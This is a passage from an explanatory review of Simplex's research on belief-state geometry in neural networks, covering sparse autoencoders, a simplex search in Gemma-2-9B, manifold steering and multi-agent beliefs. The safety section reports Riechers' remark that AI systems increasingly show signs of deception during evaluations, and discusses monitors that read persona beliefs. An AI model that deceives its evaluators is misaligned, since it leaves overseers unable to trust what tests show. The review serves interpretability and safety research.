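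Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several known problems with SAEs. Two training runs can divide the same shape differently and so produce different latents. Strengthening a single latent can push the activations off the shape, which would make it an unreliable way to change a model's behaviour. To recover the shapes, the researchers grouped latents by whether they tended to fire together or exclude one another. This worked better than grouping them by direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, because latents for distant parts of a shape may point in different directions. The method recovered the temperature and colour shapes and found another for measurement error in scientific texts, but the researchers still consider it an unreliable workaround.

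These results support Simplex's claim that features can be multi-dimensional shapes that SAEs break up. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* cites the 2026 work by Shai and colleagues among its evidence for curved geometry. But the results do not show that the shapes are belief states, because Bhalla and colleagues found their known shapes by varying a word in a prompt, such as a temperature or a colour, and did not derive them from the statistics of text.

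A shape fitted through a few points can also mislead. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the circle of weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activations steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They also wrote prompts that split the probability between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves."

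If the model represented a belief over the seven days linearly, its activations for an even split between two days should lie halfway between the points for those days. Instead, the activations stayed in line with one day or the other and moved 21–27% closer to the centre of the circle. So the gaps between days seem to represent neither times in between nor divided beliefs. This is only mild evidence against both Simplex's account and the continuous circle, because the prompts state the odds outright. The model may store those odds as facts about the flight, separately from its uncertainty about the text to come.

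### Were networks tangled in the first place?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata challenges the reason for building SAEs. Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in an early image-recognition network, and now thinks that he and others misread it. The best-known case was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now attributes this to a V shape common to both.

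For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He argues that neurons often acquire seemingly unrelated jobs by gradually extending earlier ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself". If this is typical, researchers can study neurons directly, without an SAE to untangle them.

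In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. In another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The full explanation of a prediction might therefore keep getting longer as models grow, even if each neuron is clear.

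Finding that each neuron responds to only one feature would not rule out superposition either. A transformer layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. If most of those neurons respond to different features, the stream they write to may have to carry more features than it has dimensions, which is what superposition means. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, points out that neurons can also respond to several features without superposition, for example if the features are orthogonal but don't line up with the neurons.

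Cammarata's essay weakens the case for SAEs, but its account competes with Simplex's rather than supporting it. His basic unit is the neuron, while Simplex looks for shapes that may be spread over many neurons. The triangle example also applies to his evidence, since a neuron that covered one patch of a belief geometry would seem to have one main function. So even if most neurons are easy to label, each could be a complete feature or a piece of one.

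### Combining the two approaches

An SAE whose basic units were small subspaces could avoid the problem in the triangle example. If the penalty counted the whole triangle as one active unit, wherever the belief lay inside it, cutting the triangle into patches would not lower the penalty. The SAE could still assume that most units are inactive at any moment, as superposition requires. Simplex hopes to redesign SAEs to match the units that networks compute with, and Goodfire is developing methods that look for shapes directly.

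Simplex's small networks could be a benchmark for these designs because they learned a known geometry by training on prediction, whereas Bhalla and colleagues put the shapes into their artificial data by hand. Researchers could check whether a new SAE recovers the Mess3 triangle whole before trying it on a language model.

SAEs could help locate belief geometry in large models. Groups of related latents give candidate subspaces even when nobody can calculate the beliefs in advance, and Levinson used such groups to search Gemma-2-9B.

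## Does the theory hold in large language models, and would it make them safer?

Nobody knows how to calculate the correct belief states for ordinary text, so researchers who search for them in a large language model can't check their results against known answers. Levinson attempted such a search in April 2026, with a scholarship and computing resources from Simplex.

### A search for triangles in Gemma

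The search covered one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, and started from the 16,384 latents of an existing SAE. Levinson grouped latents whose directions lay close to a shared subspace of a few dimensions, then added up each group's contributions to the residual stream on web text and fit a simplex to the resulting points. The fit describes each point as a weighted mixture of the simplex's corners. If a group carries a belief state, these weights should correspond to the probabilities of the hidden states.

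Thirteen groups looked enough like simplexes with three or more corners to justify further tests. As a control, Levinson sorted the latents into random groups of the same sizes, and three of these "null" groups passed the same screening.

A triangle is weak evidence of a belief, because latents that respond to different kinds of text can also form a triangle. If that is all they do, the best single latent should predict the next token as well as the position in the triangle does. Levinson tested this on the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most. One regression predicted each token's log-probability from the position, and others predicted it from one latent at a time. A group passed if the position predicted better than the best latent consistently across the 50 tokens. Levinson ran the test separately on samples near the corners and samples from the interior. The interior samples are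 more informative, because one specialised latent can already predict well near a corner.

Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of the test.

| What the corners seem to distinguish | Latents | Tokens where position wins, near corners | Tokens where position wins, interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words, function words, specialised vocabulary | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
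| Simple, formal and complex syntax | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| Function words, nouns, predicates | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| Simple, formal third-person and instructional text | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| Third, first and second person | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |

According to the text and the individual results, no null group passed either version, but one table caption says a null group passed on interior samples.

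Levinson calls this five-to-zero contrast the central result, but three null groups are too few to make it convincing. If real and null groups were equally likely to pass, and five of the 16 passed, all three null groups would still fail about 29% of the time. The null groups were also larger, with 17 to 51 latents compared with 4 to 26 in the real groups, so the position had to outperform more latents for a null group to pass.

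The test also favors the position in the triangle, because a position consists of two independent numbers and a latent is only one. Two unrelated facts about a text could together predict the next token better than either does alone, without forming a belief. Comparing the position with the best pair of latents would be a stricter test.

Levinson also tried to steer the model's behaviour by pushing its activations toward one corner. A second language model then judged whether the resulting text matched a description of that corner. This only works if the judge can recognise the descriptions in ordinary text, and the four groups that passed on interior samples did not meet that requirement. Only the group for grammatical person both passed a prediction test and qualified for steering. Its score of 0.419 was the highest of all, but the null groups scored up to 0.358.

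Even this group may not be a triangle. The second-person corner may just be a default state, because the judge could rarely recognise it in unaltered text and 78% of the samples near any corner were near that one. Steering worked mainly along the line between the third-person and first-person corners, and the search had excluded two-cornered shapes because nothing distinguishes them from an ordinary linear feature. In the interior of the triangle, position explained none of the variation in token probabilities, while the best latent explained about 9%.

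Levinson describes the findings as preliminary and says that confirming them would require texts with reliable labels for the hidden state. The theory also predicts how the position should move with each new token. This search did not test that prediction, but such labels would make a test possible.

### Geometry without the theory

Researchers at Goodfire have found clearer geometry in language models by choosing tasks with a known hidden quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. Its activations followed one smooth curve as the mean varied and another as the spread varied. When the mean suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the predictions quickly moved to the new mean but became much wider,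 and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. We would expect something similar from an observer unsure which distribution was now active.

The curves seem to conflict with the linear representations in Simplex's experiments. When Sarfati and colleagues moved the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward 700, the predictions became far too wide along the way. Moving along the curve instead kept the spread close to its original value. They conclude that a purely linear description is often inadequate.

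But a linear representation of beliefs could produce the same result. Suppose each corner of a simplex represents certainty about one possible mean. The corners do not lie on a line, so a path through them bends, and the point halfway between two corners represents equal belief in both. An observer who considers means of 300 and 700 equally likely, with a standard deviation of 100 in either case, predicts a two-humped distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. The experiment is therefore compatible with Simplex's account, but it does not test that account, because the researchers found the curves in the activations and did not derive them from the theory.

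In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tried this kind of steering in Llama 3.1 8B on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. Moving the activations along a fitted curve took the answer through neighbouring values, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while moving them in a straight line made it jump. On average, predictions along the curve were 2.8 times closer than those along the straight line to the predictions the model makes without intervention. The researchers also searched for activations that would produce natural predictions, and the paths they found resembled the original curve.

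This is good evidence that the geometry affects what the model does. However, the curves reflect which days or ages are close to each other. They don't show that the model tracks the hidden state of whatever produced the text.

Simplex's founders have also worked on a large model. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate 1,000 reasoning transcripts from another model, DeepSeek R1. They kept the original weights fixed and gave each weight matrix an adapter, which reads the activations along one direction and writes along another. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model, but on three benchmarks they produced 73–90% of the improvement that full retraining did.

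Ward and colleagues trained an SAE on the 448 numbers that the adapters produce for each token, one per adapter. A language model classified 62% of the SAE's latents as having a single clear meaning, compared with 22% of the individual adapters. Attempts to steer the reasoning model with the adapters were inconclusive. The study is useful for understanding reasoning models, but it relies on the standard tools that Simplex hopes to improve and does not test for belief geometry.

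### How the theory could help with safety

Part of Simplex's argument that the theory would improve safety does not depend on finding belief states in a large model. In a funding proposal, Simplex planned to use networks with known belief states to build benchmarks for SAEs.

Before searching Gemma, Levinson ran the same procedure on a small transformer that had learned three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks at once. The procedure found a separate group of latents for each process, but these groups explained only 31% to 89% of the variation in the correct beliefs. Levinson could not have learned how much the procedure misses from the Gemma results alone.

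Simplex also hopes to improve safety evaluations, which mostly test how a model behaves on a chosen set of inputs. Riechers told Mahalingam that AI systems increasingly show signs of deception, especially during such evaluations, and that researchers need to understand the geometry of activations to find out what causes this behaviour. This was a motivation for the research, not a result. A belief state describes a network's predictions about what comes next, and it isn't obvious how to detect an intention to deceive from those predictions.

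Shai told Filan he hopes that researchers who can connect internal structures to behaviour will know what a model could do on unfamiliar inputs. The funding proposal gives the example of a network trained on two versions of the Zero-One-Random process, one with the tokens A and B and the other with X and Y. Simplex expects the two belief geometries to be nearly orthogonal if the network learns the versions as separate patterns, and to line up if it learns what they have in common. If they line up, the network should also be able to predict sequences that mix all four letters, even though it never saw any in training. Researchers could then predict how a network will generalise from its internal geometry.

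Shallow Review's *Representation structure and geometry*, a survey page on this kind of research, mentions guiding a model's training as another possible use.

Riechers also sees the theory's generality as an advantage. He told Filan that most of its results are not about neural networks, so the lessons should still apply when today's architectures change. This is plausible for data like the training data, because any network that predicts the same data well has to solve the same problem. But Simplex says in its progress report that behaviour outside the training data will also depend on the architecture. The theory may therefore be least general in unfamiliar situations, which are a major concern for safety.

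### Working out who is writing

Simplex explains in-context learning as belief updating. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. The training text comes from many sources, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and Python code, so a good predictor has to infer which source the text comes from and what state that source is in. A few examples of a task are evidence about the source, and the predictions improve as this evidence accumulates. Simplex suggests that the same applies to personas, since the tone of a prompt is evidence about what kind of person is writing.

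Simplex illustrates this with 29 coins whose chances of landing heads are 1/30, 2/30 and so on up to 29/30. Suppose an observer knows that one of these coins is being tossed, but not which one, and the coin is fair. Before the first toss, the observer gives heads a probability of 1/2, which is correct. If the first toss is heads, the observer considers coins biased toward heads more likely, and the observer's probability of another heads rises to 0.66.

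The observer's predictions have become worse. We can measure this by the average surprise per toss, which is at least 1 bit for a fair coin. It rises from 1 bit to 1.07 after one toss and about 1.09 after two or three, then falls back toward 1 as the evidence for a fair coin builds up. Simplex found the same temporary rise in trained networks. In both the theory and the experiments, the rise is larger and the recovery slower when the training data contains more coins.

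A model's behaviour on one prompt therefore depends on everything else it trained on. If this is also true of personas, an unusual prompt could make a model act like a character its developers never considered. A monitor that could read the model's belief about the persona might give an early warning. But the coin experiments only tested how well small networks predict, so they support the account of in-context learning but did not test its extension to personas.

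### Toy data and uncertain payoffs

Most of the evidence for this programme comes from small networks and artificial data. In its funding proposal, Simplex says it fully expects its results to generalise but considers it essential to check. It also names three ways the approach could fall short: important structure may depend on the details of an architecture, real networks don't predict optimally, and the methods may not scale to the largest models.

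A project at a hackathon that Simplex helped run partly answers the objection about imperfect prediction. It found that networks with limited capacity represent coarser versions of the belief geometry, as the theory predicts. Astera, which funds Simplex, says on its page *AI Safety* that Simplex is now extending its approach to frontier systems. The Gemma study is a step in this direction, but its results are too ambiguous to answer the objection about scale.

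In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for working on problems with measurable payoffs rather than ambitious reverse-engineering. Its argument was about ambitious interpretability in general, not Simplex in particular, but it applies to any programme whose main benefits depend on a theory that is still developing.

Riechers gave Filan two reasons to value understanding for its own sake. It can suggest new interventions, and it can help people make better decisions, for example by showing why some path would go badly. Benchmarks for SAEs would also be a fairly concrete benefit. The clearest practical gain from geometry so far is the smoother steering that Wurgaft and colleagues achieved, but they got it by fitting curves to activations, which did not require computational mechanics. To meet DeepMind's standard, Simplex would have to show that knowing the belief states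 helps with a practical task more than simpler methods do.

A reader who commented on Simplex's progress report worried that the research might contribute more to AI capabilities than to safety. Astera says it weighs potential harms before releasing code or publishing results. This could limit the damage from a particular finding, but a better theory of prediction might still help developers build stronger models more than it helps safety researchers.

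### From prediction to action

Filan raised the more theoretical problem that computational mechanics mostly describes an observer predicting a process that something else generates, while an AI agent also acts and so changes what it will observe next. Riechers replied that preliminary work on devices with both inputs and outputs existed but needed much more development.

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to agents that interact. Two agents each receive the other's output as input, emit an output and update their own hidden state. The paper proves that an observer who starts with independent beliefs about the two agents, and sees everything they emit, can keep these beliefs separate indefinitely. The agents affect each other only through outputs the observer sees, so the observer can update the belief about one agent without knowing the other's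 hidden state.

As with independent processes, separate beliefs need far fewer dimensions than a joint belief. In one experiment, agents passed messages around a circle, as in the game of telephone. To track the agents separately, the observer needs eight dimensions per agent, or 40 for five agents. A joint belief about all five could need up to 59,048. With three or more agents, the transformers used almost exactly the number of dimensions that separate beliefs require.

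For two interacting agents, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992, meaning they explained at least 99.2% of the variation. Ehrlich and colleagues then ran the kind of causal test that the early belief-state experiments lacked. They replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, which moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those that Bayes' rule gives for the edited beliefs. The edit worked less well for some of the other processes they tried.

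Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that researchers could divide a large model into components and then interpret, audit and steer them one at a time. A monitor would then only have to watch a small subspace. But their results also show that this becomes harder when the observer can't see one agent's outputs, because the observer's beliefs about the two agents become entangled. In one example, the ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the trained transformers also used more. Real interactions often have hidden parts, such as another system's private reasoning.

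This only partly answers Filan's objection, because the transformer predicted two agents and never chose an action itself. The experiment shows that a network can hold separate, usable beliefs about agents. It doesn't show that belief states explain how an agent decides what to do.

Reinforcement learning makes this gap more important. After training a model to predict text, developers often train it further to earn rewards, and the theorems about prediction don't cover that objective. Beliefs may still be useful, since an agent that can't see the full state of its environment can in principle choose the best action from its belief about that state. But the agent needs only the distinctions that affect its reward, and further training could erase the others.

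The adapter study offers limited reassurance about reinforcement learning. A small change to the model produced most of the improvement in reasoning, but Ward and colleagues trained their adapters to predict the tokens of existing transcripts, so they did not test what reinforcement learning does to a network's beliefs. MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, lists interpretability of reinforcement-learning models among the projects Simplex's founders could supervise.
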